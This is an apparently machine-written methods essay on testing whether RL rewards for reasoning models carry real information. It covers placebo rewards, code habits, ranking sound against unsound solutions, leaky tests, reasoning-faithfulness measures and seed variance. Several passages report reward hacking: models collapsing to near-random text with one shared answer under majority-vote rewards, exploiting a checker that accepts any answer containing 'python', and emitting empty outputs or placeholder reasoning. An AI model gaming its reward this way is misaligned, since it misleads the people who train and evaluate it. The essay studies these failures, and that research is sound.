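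A different calculation gives a lower figure. Suppose training changed only how often the model used code, and accuracy stayed at 60.9% with code and 28.0% without it. At step 150 of the random run, 82% of answers contained code, so the expected score would be 0.82 × 60.9 + 0.18 × 28.0 ≈ 55.0%. That is 5.6 points above the starting score, or about 36% of the actual 15.6-point gain. The partial contribution counts all the improvement on the switched problems as the effect of code, while this calculation counts only the average difference in accuracy between answers with and without code. Neither is a causal estimate, which would require an experiment that directly changes how often the model uses code.

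### Encouraging and forbidding code

The simplest such experiment uses a prompt. When Shao and colleagues made their models begin answers with a Python opening, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose by 15.0 points, about 70% of what it gained from 300 steps of training with random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 24.2 points. The Llama and OLMo models lost accuracy, which fits their lack of a useful coding habit.

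A gain from a prompt is not enough to identify the habit responsible, though. The meaningless filler text in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* helped the same model more than the Python opening did. A researcher would need to know how often the model wrote code in response to the filler. If it wrote more code, the two results support each other. If not, the default prompt was hurting the model's performance in some other way, and the Python opening may have helped partly by replacing that prompt.

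Shao and colleagues also trained models with a reward of 1 for any answer containing the word "python" and 0 for the rest. Within 20 steps, more than 99% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers contained code. The two Qwen2.5-Math models improved at least as much as they had with the prompt, while the others improved little. This is strong evidence that encouraging the habit of writing code is enough to raise these models' scores, but it does not show that the habit causes the gains under other rewards.

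To test that, the researchers added a condition to three of the rewards: an answer could earn a 1 only if it did not contain the word "python". The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B differed:

- **Format only.** The gain disappeared.
- **Wrong label.** The gain on MATH-500 was as large as before, but the gains on the harder AMC and AIME problems were smaller.
- **Ground truth.** The model still improved.

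The wrong-label result is the most informative, because it shows that the model can make the same gain on MATH-500 without a reward for writing code. Shao and colleagues suggest that other habits, such as repeating itself less, may have produced the gain instead. The format-only result is harder to interpret, because the added condition can penalise code as well as remove the encouragement to use it. If all eight answers in a group are properly boxed and five use code, those five get negative advantages and the other three get positive ones. The reward therefore pushes the model away from its more accurate method, and the lost accuracy could cancel a gain unrelated to code.

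The same ban on Python helped models that are bad at code. OLMo2-7B-SFT had got worse under the format-only and wrong-label rewards, neither of which checks for correct answers, but it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points respectively when the ban was added. A researcher who tested only the combined reward might have credited the format or wrong-label reward with an improvement that came from discouraging the use of Python.

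In their 2026 summary, Shao and colleagues present code reasoning as one example of a habit that training can amplify without teaching new skills. The evidence supports that description better than the claim that code is the main cause of every gain. The Fudan team found Python in the model's answers to incomplete test questions, so some of the code may come from memorised solutions.

### Looking for habits behind a new reward

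The Python case suggests a procedure for any new reward. The first step, before training, is to list the habits that the reward might encourage. A good way to find them is to read a few hundred of the base model's rollouts, sorted by the new reward. Likely habits include writing code, checking an answer by substitution, restating the question, repeating text, and ending with a confident sentence.

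How much a habit matters depends partly on how often the model shows it at the start and how much extra reward it earns. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues with a faulty checker that accepted wrong answers if they contained a certain word or phrase. The damage rose with the product of these two quantities. With "python" as the trigger, final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. With the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it, because the extra reward was too small.

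The same product, frequency times score advantage, can rank the habits on a list. In an invented example, a judge model scores answers from 0 to 10. Answers that check their result make up 20% of rollouts and score 2 points higher than the rest, which gives 0.20 × 2 = 0.40. Answers with confident endings make up 5% and score 3 points higher, giving 0.15. Answers that restate the question make up 60% but score only 0.1 points higher, giving 0.06. Checking is therefore the habit to examine first. A rare habit with a large advantage should stay on the list, since it can spread once training begins.

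At every checkpoint, the team should record how often each habit occurs and how accurate the answers are with and without it. They should do this for every reward, including the placebo and ground-truth rewards. If a habit spreads equally under all of them, its spread does not depend on the new reward's information.

The next step is to induce the habit in the base model by prompting alone. The team should compare the results with those from a neutral prompt of similar length, to separate the effect of checking from the effect of changing the prompt. They should also confirm that the prompt changed the habit, because a model may write that it will check its answer and then not do so.

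Blocking the habit is harder. A penalty like the ban on Python teaches the model to avoid the habit, with the side effects described above. A cleaner method prevents the habit during generation, for example by giving zero probability to the marker that opens a code block. No rollout then contains such a block, so the reward cannot favour or punish it. The team should apply the same restriction when it tests the base model and the trained models, and look for substitutes, such as code written as ordinary text. A habit like checking has no single marker, so the team may have to detect it with a classifier and replace the affected rollouts.

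Suppose the team tests all its models on newly written problems and gets these gains, each measured against the base model under the same restriction.

| Reward (all results invented) | Checking allowed | Checking blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | +3 | +2 |
| New reward | +12 | +5 |
| Ground truth | +16 | +13 |
| New reward minus placebo | 9 | 3 |

Blocking the checking habit reduces the reward-specific gain from 9 points to 3, so about two thirds of that gain depends on checking. The ground-truth reward's lead over the placebo shrinks only from 13 points to 11, so the model can still learn without checking. Without this control, the drop from 9 to 3 might only mean that the restriction made all learning harder.

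Whether this counts against the reward depends on what its designers claim. The result supports a claim that the reward encourages models to check their work, but it offers a narrower explanation for most of the evidence that the reward recognises sound arguments in general. The prompt experiment shows whether the training was worthwhile. If asking the base model to check its work adds 8 points more than a neutral prompt does, a user could get most of the benefit without any training. If it adds only 1 point, training may have taught the model to check more effectively or at better moments. The remaining 3 points could reflect better reasoning or a habit missing from the list. The most direct way to look for such a habit is to read the problems that only the new reward's model solved.

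## Testing whether the reward ranks sound reasoning above unsound reasoning

Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. A ground-truth reward gives this solution the same score of 1 as a proper one. Yet that reward can beat its placebos, work on several model families and raise scores on new problems. The controls described so far can therefore show that a reward's content matters, but that content may be the correctness of the final answer, or something that tends to accompany it. To test whether a reward measures reasoning, researchers need solutions whose reasoning someone has judged separately from their answers.

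### A ranking test on labelled solutions

Researchers can run this test before training. They sample several solutions per question from the base model, since training will compare these rollouts first. Experts then label each solution's answer and reasoning separately, without seeing its reward. The researchers compute the new reward for each solution and pair each sound solution with each unsound one for the same question. The ranking rate is the share of these pairs in which the sound solution gets the higher reward, with ties counting half, so a random reward averages 50%.

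Here are eight invented solutions to one question:

| Solution | Answer | Reasoning | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct | Sound | 9 |
| B | Correct | Sound | 6 |
| C | Correct | Unsound | 8 |
| D | Correct | Unsound | 7 |
| E | Wrong (copying slip at the end) | Otherwise sound | 5 |
| F | Wrong | Unsound | 4 |
| G | Wrong | Unsound | 3 |
| H | Wrong | Unsound | 2 |

Three sound and five unsound solutions make 15 pairs. The new reward ranks A above all five unsound solutions, and B and E above three each, so its ranking rate is 11/15 ≈ 73%. An answer key, which checks only the final answer, scores 9.5/15 ≈ 63% on the same pairs because sound solutions are more often correct. Among the four correct solutions, the new reward puts two of the four sound-unsound pairs in the right order. That is 50%, no better than chance, so it has shown no ability to tell a good argument from a bad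 one when both end in the right answer.

The rate among correct answers is therefore the most important result, and the sample needs enough correct answers with bad reasoning to estimate it. Researchers can find these by looking at questions with few possible answers, or ones where a common mistake happens to give the right number. They can also insert errors into sound solutions, but natural examples are better because a reward might detect the editing instead of the error.

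Comparing solutions across questions would be misleading. Suppose an easy question has nine sound solutions and one unsound one, all with a reward of 8, and a hard question has one sound solution and nine unsound ones, all with a reward of 3. The pooled ranking rate is 90%, even though the reward scores all solutions to the same question equally. Under GRPO, this reward would produce no update.

### Checking the labels

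Expert labels can be wrong too. Gupta and Joshi report errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large collection of step-by-step ratings of mathematical solutions. If 10% of the solutions in each labelled class belong in the other, and the mistakes are unrelated to the reward, a reward that ranks the sound solution higher in 80% of pairs will appear to do so in only 74%. At least two experts should label each difficult case.

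A language model can label far more solutions than experts can, but its mistakes may be related to the reward, especially if the reward comes from a similar model. Both might favour the same confident style, which would make the ranking rate too high. Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. In one study cited by Gupta and Joshi, nine frontier judges were worth only about two independent votes. Researchers should first test the judge on expert-labelled solutions, particularly correct answers with doubtful reasoning.

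A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the solutions. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, asked frontier models to distinguish good programs from wrong ones that had passed weak tests. On programs by small models, GPT-5.6 ranked about 96% of pairs correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%, compared with 63% to 67% for a ranking by code length. On their own programs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 62% and MiMo-v2.5-Pro 64%. These were different sets of programs, so the drop does not show that models are lenient towards themselves. Even the lower figures may overstate the judges' accuracy. About four fifths of the wrong programs had no good program for the same task, so a judge could score well partly by recognising which tasks had weak tests.

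### Information beyond the prior

A ranking rate above 50% among correct answers may still come from something simpler than judging the argument. Sound solutions may be longer or tidier, or the base model may already give them a higher probability. The question is whether the reward still predicts soundness once these properties are held fixed. In the notation used earlier for random rewards, this requires

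I(R; S | Q, Z) > 0

where R is the reward, S is whether the reasoning is sound, Q is the question, and Z stands for the answer's correctness, the solution's length and format, its share of the majority vote and the base model's likelihood of the text.

One way to estimate this is to fit a regression:

log-odds(sound) = question effect + a·correct + b·length + c·format + d·vote share + e·base likelihood + w·reward

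Researchers fit it with and without the last term, then compare the predictions on questions they left out of the fitting. If the reward adds nothing to the predictions, its apparent skill came from the other properties. A simpler method uses matched pairs, as in these invented results:

| Pairs of sound and unsound solutions to the same question | Ranking rate |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 78% |
| Both answers correct | 66% |
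| Also similar in length and format | 61% |
| Also similar in base-model likelihood | 52% |

When a question has a single right answer, comparing only correct solutions also holds the majority vote fixed, because both solutions in each pair give the same answer and so have the same number of votes. The reward in the table seems to reflect the answer, the solution's length and its likelihood under the base model, but little else.

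A reward like this can still be useful for training, since reinforcing likely solutions may raise accuracy, but the finding limits what its designers can claim. Restricting comparisons to arguments of equal length requires judgement. If an argument is unsound because it omits a step, the restriction removes a legitimate reason for its low score. Reporting results before and after each restriction lets readers see which one made the difference.

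### Rewards computed from the model itself

A majority-vote reward gives the same score to every solution with the same answer. Its ranking rate among correct solutions is therefore exactly 50%, whatever the model or question, so it cannot measure reasoning directly. It can help only to the extent that common answers tend to be correct and correct answers tend to come from sound methods.

Confidence rewards can separate two solutions with the same answer. He and colleagues compare several, including

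r = (1/T) Σₜ log π(yₜ)

which is the average log-probability of the T tokens in the solution. In the first update, π is the base model, so this reward is the base model's own average likelihood. Once that is held fixed, the reward does not vary, and it carries no information beyond the prior. Another version, self-certainty, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform. It can differ between equally likely texts, but it also gives a high score to a confident mistake.

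Such rewards can still work well for a while. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority votes among 32 rollouts per question. When they trained on the MATH collection or on past AIME problems, the model's best scores on other competition problems matched those from training on true answers. Accuracy roughly doubled, although the size of that gain is uncertain because the reported baselines for this model family are low. They used RLOO, so GRPO's clipping could not have caused the gains.

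On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, training on the majority vote reached 75% of the final performance of training on true answers. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the run with true answers kept improving. At the same point, the majority-vote reward jumped and the model's output probabilities moved sharply away from their starting values. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same answer to almost every question. This maximizes the reward, because every rollout earns 1 when they all give the same answer.

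Later work found similar failures in other models. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared majority vote with self-certainty on several models and subjects. Under prolonged training, every model failed except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which stayed stable with majority vote but collapsed after about 200 steps with self-certainty. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes a solution whose steps were correct but whose final box contained "0", not the answer those steps pointed to. The solution was rewarded because "0" matched the consensus.

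*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) helps explain the direction of these changes by proving that a reward for matching the model's likeliest answer drives that answer's probability towards 1, whether or not it is right. The proof treats one question in isolation, however, and the earlier result from Wilson and colleagues shows that wrong votes on different questions can cancel out. They also found that the update kept its direction when they reversed up to 30% of the true labels at random, but lost it when they reversed the same share by a common rule, which penalised the longest correct answers and rewarded the shortest wrong ones. A habit of answering "0" everywhere is a similarly systematic error, because every question pushes the model the same way. This may be why a vote can work at first and fail once the model finds a shortcut that it can use on many questions.

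Several remedies delay the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues took votes once from the base model and kept them as fixed labels, which made training more stable with similar accuracy. Training on the easiest third of DAPO, which they could identify from the model's own agreement, avoided collapse for three passes through the data. They also stopped training at the right moment, but needed true answers for 1% of the data to do so. *Co-rewarding* checks agreement across rephrased versions of a question. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers start disappearing from the votes, but notes that such safeguards leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

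The amount of data also matters. When Shafayat et al. trained on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the model settled on one answer per problem, the updates faded, and accuracy stayed high. He et al. also found that training on small datasets was safe, even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong. They found that the timing of collapse depends more on the model's prior than on the training settings, and they propose using this timing to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with true answers.

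Training on true answers can make a model's confidence less informative. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that gives each possible answer a probability. If an answer is right 70% of the time, the expected reward for sampling a correct answer is highest when the model gives that answer a probability of 100%. Under a proper scoring rule, the expected score is highest when the model gives it 70%. With the paper's rule, the expected score is 0.58 for reporting 70% and 0.40 for reporting 100%.

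They trained four small models with this rule. At a 20% error rate on answered questions, these models could answer 12 to 38 percentage points more of the test than models trained with GRPO. When the task was to verify mathematical answers, confidence sometimes separated errors from correct answers better even though overall accuracy fell. A study should therefore measure both the ranking rate and the benchmark score, because one can improve without the other. The ranking here is of answers, so it doesn't directly measure reasoning.

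### When a reward for answers favours sound reasoning

A reward for correct answers can encourage sound reasoning without measuring it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove this under one main condition. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning reaches the correct answer, β the same chance for unsound reasoning, and p the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. In large groups with varying rewards, the average advantages are

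sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ  unsound: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Sound reasoning has the higher average whenever α exceeds β.

Suppose 40% of rollouts have sound reasoning (p = 0.4), and sound reasoning reaches the correct answer 80% of the time (α = 0.8) while unsound reasoning does so 30% of the time (β = 0.3). Half the rollouts are then correct, the reward's standard deviation σ is 0.5, and the average advantage is +0.6 for sound reasoning and −0.4 for unsound reasoning. The reward therefore favors sound reasoning on average, but 36% of the correct rollouts have unsound reasoning, and each gets an advantage of +1, the same as a correct rollout with sound reasoning. If guessing succeeds more often than careful work, for instance because long derivations often contain a slip, the signs of the average advantages reverse and training discourages sound reasoning.

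Multiple-choice questions make β unusually large. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, describe it as

β = (1 − λ)s + λ/n

where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of pure guessing, and s is the tendency to choose the right option for other bad reasons, such as eliminating silly alternatives. With λ = 0.5, s = 0.8 and two options, β is 0.65. Ten options reduce it to 0.45, but so do two options with a more tempting wrong answer that lowers s to 0.4.

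Guo and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 to label sampled responses and had people check the labels. Correct answers with flawed reasoning made up 24.1% of responses when questions had two answer options and 9.5% when they had ten. On a set of medical questions, replacing weak wrong options with tempting ones lowered the share from 26.0% to 11.0%.

The choice of wrong options also affected what the models learned. After training on two-option questions, Qwen2-7B scored 47.0% on a ten-option test when the wrong option in training was the one it was most likely to choose, and 39.9% when it was the one it was least likely to choose. Training with easily eliminated options also produced shorter responses. Models did best when training and test questions had the same number of options, so a higher score after training on ten options may partly reflect practice with the test's format.

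### False rewards from a leaky test suite

A program can pass its tests and still be wrong, and a weak test that accepts a wrong program will accept it every time. Zhang measured the consequences in an experiment with preregistered main comparisons and success criteria. Two groups of runs trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 programming tasks for 400 steps, using the same five seeds. The reward required passing the original tests (about three per task) in one group and a separate set of about 105 tests per task in the other.

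The runs with weak tests received 8.37 points more training reward than the other runs. On new tasks, where both groups were scored with the larger test sets, they finished only 0.20 points behind (90% interval from 0.42 ahead to 0.74 behind). The false rewards inflated the training score but had little measurable effect on ability, so the training reward would have misled a researcher who used it as evidence of progress.

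Zhang also inspected all 2,821 programs that passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% were actually wrong, with a 95% interval of 36% to 61%. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests or time limits. A stricter checker can still be wrong, so its labels need inspection too.

The share of false rewards did not grow during training, and the untrained models already produced the same kinds of wrong output. A simple audit of the base model largely predicted which tasks would have the problem. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and measured the share of those passing the weak tests that failed the stronger ones. Across tasks, this share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of false rewards during training. The pattern held in two other model families. Zhang also found no growth in the share of false rewards in a further 800-step experiment, although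 it had low statistical power for one family.

These errors may have been fairly harmless because no single trick worked across tasks. The faulty checker described earlier did allow such a trick, since it accepted any answer containing "python", and training with it ruined the model. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger the errors. Zhang's models were small and the training runs were short, so larger models might still find weaknesses that these did not.

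### Counting only sound solutions

Researchers can also measure soundness after training. Wen and colleagues propose CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning. It is the chance that at least one of K sampled solutions has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. If G solutions include D that meet both conditions,

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) / C(G, K)

This is the pass@k formula, except that D counts only solutions with both a right answer and sound reasoning. Suppose that four of eight solutions have the right answer but only one of the four is sound. Pass@4 is 1 − 1/70 ≈ 99%, while CoT-Pass@4 is 1 − 35/70 = 50%. Wen and colleagues also report D divided by the number of correct answers, here 1/4, which measures how reliably a correct answer indicates sound reasoning.

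They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained to produce correct answers. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the base model caught up on ordinary Pass@K, but the trained model kept a clear lead on CoT-Pass@K up to K = 1,024. The difference was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC, where the base model soon found sound solutions. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

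Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked both measures. Sound reasoning became more common among correct answers from the first steps, even though the reward treats all correct answers alike. Sound methods probably spread because they lead to correct answers more often. But the process was slow. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial share of those solutions still contained flawed reasoning.

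The judge is the weak point of this evidence. Wen and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model to check solutions by models four times its size. They ran it several times per solution, reported results under lenient and strict voting rules, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Repeated runs reduce random mistakes but don't remove errors the judge makes every time.

Large values of K also magnify small error rates. If a base model reaches the right answer 20 times in 1,024 attempts, always by unsound reasoning, a judge that wrongly accepts 10% of such solutions has an 88% chance of accepting at least one and counting the problem as solved. Such errors would mostly help the base model, so they cannot easily explain the trained model's lead.

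It is more worrying here if the judge makes the opposite error and rejects sound solutions because they are terse or untidy, since it may then penalise the base model for its style. Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand and found that base models often had a valid argument. To test the judge directly, researchers could rewrite solutions from both models in the same style, hide their origin, and compare the judge's verdicts with those of experts. As an example of how much style can matter, Gupta and Joshi cite a model trained on step-by-step scores that lost 43% of its gain in reward when its solutions were rephrased.

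### Whether the reasoning affects the answer

Even a sound argument may have played no part in producing the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* introduces two measures that address this. The first, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the written reasoning short after each token and makes the model answer immediately. It is

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

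where pₖ is the probability of the model's original answer after the first k tokens of reasoning, p_T is the probability after all T tokens, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 at every cut, CIR is 0, because the model had settled on it before it began to reason. If the probability is 0.1 for the first 90% of the text and 0.9 for the rest, CIR is about 0.48 when measured in bits.

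The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), uses another model as a reader. A program deletes the final answer from the reasoning, and the reader works out the answer from what remains, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two results agree and 0 otherwise. Reasoning scores poorly if the reader needs the question to fill its gaps.

Training Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle, with rewards for correct answers, lowered CIR on 19 of them and SR on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18, so on these the model's answer was largely settled before it wrote any reasoning. In an extreme case, another model's entire reasoning for one type of puzzle was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. Results were better on the hardest level of the MATH collection, where accuracy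 rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

Adding CIR or SR to the reward usually raised both measures, and the solutions contained more concrete steps and calculations. Final accuracy stayed about the same as with the ordinary reward. A model could have raised SR by copying the question into its reasoning, but the improvement remained when the researchers tested a stricter version that removes any restatement of the question.

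Another remedy was to train on a few explanations written by a stronger model before reinforcement learning. On eight puzzle types where CIR and SR had both been near zero, 64 examples were enough to raise CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65. Using more examples also tended to raise final accuracy.

Neither measure establishes that reasoning is sound. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is an invalid step, but the person who does it depends on it, and anyone who follows it gets the same answer, so the solution could score well on both measures. Length may also affect the scores, since in the smallest model tested it correlated at 0.7 with CIR and 0.59 with SR. A study that uses these measures as rewards should still run the ranking test on correct answers, comparing solutions of similar length.

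### Repeating the test during training

A ranking test on the base model covers only the kinds of solution that the base model writes. Training favours whatever scores highest, so it can produce solutions missing from the original sample. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge model caused five of ten runs to collapse, mostly by settling on empty outputs within about 170 steps. A test on ordinary solutions would have missed this. They also report a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones.

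Researchers can look for some of these problems in advance by adding empty answers, single symbols and stock opening phrases to the labelled set. They can also sample many solutions per question and have experts read the ones with the highest rewards. Zhang cites a study by Zhou in which choosing the best-scoring samples, which doesn't change the model, inflated a judge's scores in the same way as training did.

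During training, the team should sample and label new solutions at fixed intervals. It should also rescore the original set with the current reward. The following results are invented:

| Training step | Average reward | Accuracy on new problems | Ranking rate, new solutions | Ranking rate, original solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 50% | 68% | 68% |
| 100 | 0.60 | 58% | 66% | 68% |
| 200 | 0.78 | 60% | 55% | 68% |
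| 300 | 0.93 | 54% | 49% | 68% |

Both ranking rates use only solutions with correct answers. The reward still ranks the original solutions as well as before, but by step 300 it no longer ranks sound solutions above unsound ones among the new solutions. The model now produces solutions that the reward misranks. If the rate for the original solutions had also fallen, the reward itself would have changed, as majority-vote and confidence rewards do when recomputed from the current model.

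A falling ranking rate is less alarming if few unsound solutions remain and those are subtle. The team should report the share of correct answers with sound reasoning alongside the ranking rate. If that share is rising, the reward may have worked, leaving mostly unsound solutions that are hard to detect. If the share is falling while the average reward climbs, the model is exploiting the reward, and further training will probably make the problem worse. The team can then use the soundness labels to help decide when to stop training, but the labels add information that the reward does not contain, so the placebo and ground-truth runs need the same stopping rule.

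## Repeated runs, error bars and a complete study worked through

A team that repeats its study without changing anything will get different scores. Chance affects which problems are in the test, which answers the model samples, and the rollouts and order of questions in training. More training runs average out the luck in training, while a larger test reduces the luck in the choice of problems, so neither can replace the other.

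### The test problems and the answers

If a model answers m problems once each and gets a share p of them right, the standard error of its score is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / m )

For 500 problems at 70% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. For 30 problems at 50%, it is about 9 points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so a score of 50% on 30 problems is compatible with a true accuracy from 32% to 68%.

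Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the problems as a random sample from a much larger pool and splits the error into two parts:

SE² = (V + S/K) / m

V is the variance across problems of the model's chance of success, S is the average variance of a single answer to a given problem, and K is the number of answers per problem. If the model always gets the same result on a given problem, S is zero and all the error comes from the choice of problems. In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V is 1/12 and S is 1/6. With 30 such problems, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points with one answer per problem and 6.5 with four, and it stays above 5.3 however many answers are sampled. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce the noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase V.

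Testing both models on the same problems makes a difference between them easier to detect, because a hard problem tends to lower both scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a test with 164 programming problems and models near 50% accuracy. If the analysis ignores the pairing and uses one answer per problem, the models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. If it uses the pairing and many answers per problem, 2 to 4 points are typically enough.

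Related problems provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Miller examined a test of 250 questions, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, but the correct figure, which accounts for translations of the same question being related, was 1.62. The same correction applies to a test that includes several versions of each problem with new numbers or a new story.

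### Repeated evaluations of the same model

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much a score can change when the model stays the same. They evaluated nine models 20 times each with different seeds, then varied the other settings.

| What changed | Comparison | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation seed | 20 evaluations per model | Up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC |
| Temperature | 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
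| Top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens | 0 to 1 | Up to 8 points |
| Hardware | Five computing clusters | Up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation software | Two frameworks | None for one model, 4.5 points for another |
| Prompt | Three formats | Lower scores without a template for instruction-tuned models |

They describe the seed effects as standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. If a model answers 30 fixed problems independently, its score cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, so the larger figures are probably ranges. In their final results, most standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 2 and 7 points. They recommend averaging at least ten evaluations on tests this small.

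Chance may also explain some of the other effects. The software comparison used three seeds per model, too few to establish a 4.5-point difference on 30 problems. The hardware effect is harder to attribute to chance. If single evaluations have a standard deviation of 5 points, and each of five identical clusters runs ten of them, the cluster averages would typically differ by about 4 points from lowest to highest, half the largest observed difference.

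Hochlehnert and colleagues then re-evaluated published models under standard conditions. The table gives the change in points from each model's starting point. R1-Distill is a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

| Model after reinforcement learning | Starting point | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | R1-Distill-1.5B | +1.0 | +2.4 | −0.7 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 | +3.0 |
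| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 | +2.9 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 | +12.2 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | +16.4 | +15.7 | +19.3 |

Of the methods applied to R1-Distill, only DeepScaleR produced robust gains across tests. The Open-RS models, whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points, did not improve significantly, and neither did STILL-3 or Light-R1. FastCuRL's gain on AIME 2025 is borderline, at about 2.3 standard errors based on the published standard deviations. Models that started from Qwen's base versions had larger, significant gains, but most of their improvement on AIME 2024 did not carry over to AIME 2025, except in the case of Open Reasoner Zero.

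These results concern released models, each from one training run. Ten evaluations of DeepScaleR show that this particular model is better than its starting point, but they don't show that a second run of the same training would work as well.

### Why placebo arms need many runs

Under informative rewards, runs with different seeds often reach similar scores. *QLPO* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7 points for ordinary GRPO on two models. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion parameters and about 0.5 or less for models with 32 billion. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the true standard deviation could be six times as large.

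Some of this spread comes from the evaluation. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sorted problems by difficulty using 32 sampled answers each. The sorting differed between models trained with different seeds, but evaluating a single model twice reproduced about 81% of that difference. Researchers should therefore evaluate at least one trained model repeatedly before attributing differences to training.

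Random rewards can produce a much wider spread. Mao and colleagues trained an early mid-training checkpoint of OLMo-2 that started at 13.5%. Eight runs with random rewards ended at 2.5%, 5%, 16%, 17.5%, 59%, 67.5%, 77% and 77.5%, a standard deviation of 33 points. Four runs with correct rewards all ended between 98.5% and 100%, although the two groups also differed in the weight of an additional loss term.

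The eight random-reward runs gained an average of 26.8 points, but no run was close to that average. Four gained between 45 and 64 points, and the other four changed by between −11 and +4. The 95% interval for the average is about −1 to +54, so readers who saw only the average and its interval would conclude that random rewards might have no effect, although the individual scores show that they sometimes produce large gains.

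If half of all runs make such gains, a study with one run has a 1 in 2 chance of missing the effect, compared with 1 in 8 for three runs and 1 in 256 for eight. But the true share is uncertain, since four successes in eight runs are compatible with anything from 16% to 84%.

Detecting rarer successes takes far more runs. On the last mid-training checkpoint, none of the first eight random-reward runs gained more than ten points, but three of the next 24 did, and two of those ended above 75%. If 3 in 32 is the true rate, a set of eight runs will contain no such gain 45% of the time. The average final score over all 32 runs was 14.0%, below the starting score of about 20.5%, because 15 runs fell to 5% or lower. A study should therefore plot every run and report how many gained or lost more than a threshold chosen in advance.

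### The best seed and the best checkpoint

Suppose two rewards are equally good and runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of five runs will, on average, score about 2.3 points above the mean. A team that compares its best of five runs with the new reward to a single placebo run should therefore expect a gain of that size from selection alone. Researchers introduce the same bias less visibly when they restart disappointing runs or tune settings only for their own method.

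*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) shows how much results can depend on the seed. On AIME problems, its method beat GRPO in pass@1 by 1.0 point with the seed used in the main experiment, but trailed by 0.1 and 0.5 points with two others, for an average advantage of about 0.1 points. In pass@256, it beat GRPO with all three seeds, by 4.4, 3.4 and 2.3 points, so that advantage is better supported.

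Choosing the best checkpoint has a similar effect. Across the mid-training checkpoints that Mao and colleagues scanned, 35 of 96 random-reward runs reached 50% accuracy at some scheduled evaluation, but only 15 finished at that level. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) compared selection rules for 24 sets of results. Selecting the best checkpoint instead of one at a fixed training budget raised scores by 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new methods. Applying the same rule to every method removed most of the bias, but selecting the best checkpoint only for the new methods would have inflated their scores by 1.7 points.

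*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) explains that choosing and scoring a checkpoint on the same problems can overstate how well it performs on new ones. A separate selection set avoids this. *PragReST* (2026), for example, generated new questions for selection and always chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on them. In a placebo comparison, using the checkpoint from a fixed final step is simpler.

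### The gain and its standard error

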